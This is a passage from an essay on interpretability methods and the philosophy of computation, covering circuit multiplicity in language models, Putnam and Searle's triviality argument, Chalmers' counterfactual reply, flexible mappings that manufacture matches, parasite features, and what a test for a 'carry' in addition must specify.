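Some of the excess may be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence, for instance by giving D after "A B C D A B C". They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at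 least 99% of their performance. The researchers' method did detect a real difference in other networks, which they had trained to use two separate rules as a check. They concluded that two circuits can look different without being different mechanisms.

Looking inside a model doesn't always settle which process is at work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and found circuits that were not interchangeable. A researcher who has found two circuits therefore has to test each one on the other's inputs.

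Yavuz found a similar surplus in ordinary language models answering two-step questions. The answer to one question was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and reaching it required identifying Simba first. When Yavuz copied in the activity of twelve neurons from a question about the film's main character, Simba became the preferred answer. This worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change the preference on its own. Because fewer than twelve neurons were enough, and they could be chosen in more than one way, it would be misleading to say that these twelve produce the answer.

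### Whether a rock runs a program

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a more general version of this problem. They argued that if an object runs a program whenever its states match the program's, then almost any complex object runs almost any program.

A simple traffic light program goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label these temperatures red, green, amber and red, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. With enough labels, it could match a much longer program. If matching states in this way were enough to count as running a process, requiring a system to run a certain process would exclude nothing.

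The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a system must also have the right counterfactual structure: it would have done what the program requires if things had gone differently. Suppose the light turns amber early when a pedestrian presses a button. Nothing we could do to the rock would both count as pressing the button and send it to the state labelled amber. Chalmers also required the program's separate parts to correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same causal relations between them.

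*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Putnam's supporters reply that if we may define states however we like, we can also find labels for what the rock would have done. For example, "amber" might mean "either 12 degrees, or 11 degrees after a tap with a hammer". *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that labels imposed from outside don't make the rock respond to interventions as the program does, because the rock has no physical organisation that updates the labelled states. This is a good objection in the case of the rock, but it helps less with a neural network, which has many parts that respond to one another in complicated ways.

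### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a similar problem arises even when researchers test networks by intervening on them. Their theorem covers networks that solve a task, keep enough information in every layer to identify the input, can produce any answer from every layer, and are large enough to hold the algorithm they are compared with. If researchers may use any mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's, a perfect match exists between any such network and any algorithm for the task. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because the match satisfies causal and counterfactual conditions like those Chalmers proposed.

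A lookup table for adding two-digit numbers shows in simplified form how this can happen. The table doesn't carry, but a researcher can make it look as if it does. To "switch off the carry" when the machine is at the entry for 27 + 64, the researcher uses a mapping that calculates the answer without the carry, 81, and moves the machine to the entry for 50 + 31. The machine then prints 81, as a machine that carries would after the same intervention, but all the arithmetic took place in the mapping. (The theorem also requires the mapping to be reversible, which is easier to achieve with a network's finely graded states than with a table.) This example resembles Anderson's recoding of pictures as descriptions, except that the researcher now has full access to the machine.

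Sutter and Minder's team also showed that such mappings can be learned. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana", and looked for an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, interventions gave almost perfect results even in untrained language models with random connections, which could not do the task. But a mapping failed when the researchers tested it on names it had not been trained on.

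One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which compute weighted sums of the neurons' activities. In the largest model tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, as the model got better at the task. We would expect this if the algorithm were in the model and not in the mapping.

*Parasite Features*, the 2026 paper with the unconnected neuron, shows that linear mappings can mislead too. Suppose one pattern of activity in a model distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, while another, unrelated pattern makes a plural verb more likely. A mapping can combine the two into a single supposed variable. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model more likely to write "are". The model appears to choose singular or plural verbs by gender, although no competent model does. Sutter and colleagues call such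 a variable a parasite feature, and produced this one in a real language model.

Nobody would believe that example, but Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues had studied. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry in it using the most restricted kind of linear mapping. With a slightly more flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues found a signal that changed the tens digit when they manipulated it, as a carry should. When they deleted the signal, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random patterns of the same size left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. The model probably wasn't using the signal to carry, though this isn't proof, because models can sometimes make up for a deleted part.

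### What a processing constraint has to specify

Suppose a tester decides that a system counts as adding only if it carries. This criterion excludes nothing unless the tester specifies which mappings may connect the carry to the system's internal states. The tester should do this before seeing the results, because a researcher who keeps trying more flexible mappings will eventually find a carry in almost anything. But a tester who allows only linear mappings could wrongly fail a system that carries in some less direct way. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a way no linear mapping can capture.

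The tester must also say which interventions the supposed carry has to survive. Copying it from one sum to another should change the tens digit by one and leave the ones digit alone. Deleting it should disrupt sums that need a carry much more than sums that don't. In both cases, the replacement values should be values the system produces in other sums, because setting neurons to zero may only remove a constant. The parasite in Llama passed the copying test but not the deletion test.

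Finally, the tester must say what new behaviour the process predicts. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm even when the mapping is contrived, but they argue that this explains little unless it helps to predict what the network will do in unexamined situations. The mapping that made the addition table seem to carry would fail this requirement on the first three-digit sum. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located the variables a model used for a task and could then predict how it would handle variants, such as judging whether a price lies between two others in a new currency. This requirement also makes some of Méloux's surplus explanations less troubling. If two of them predict the same answers to every new question and the same effects of further training, a tester can use either. If their predictions differ in some case, the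 tester can try that case to find out which is better.
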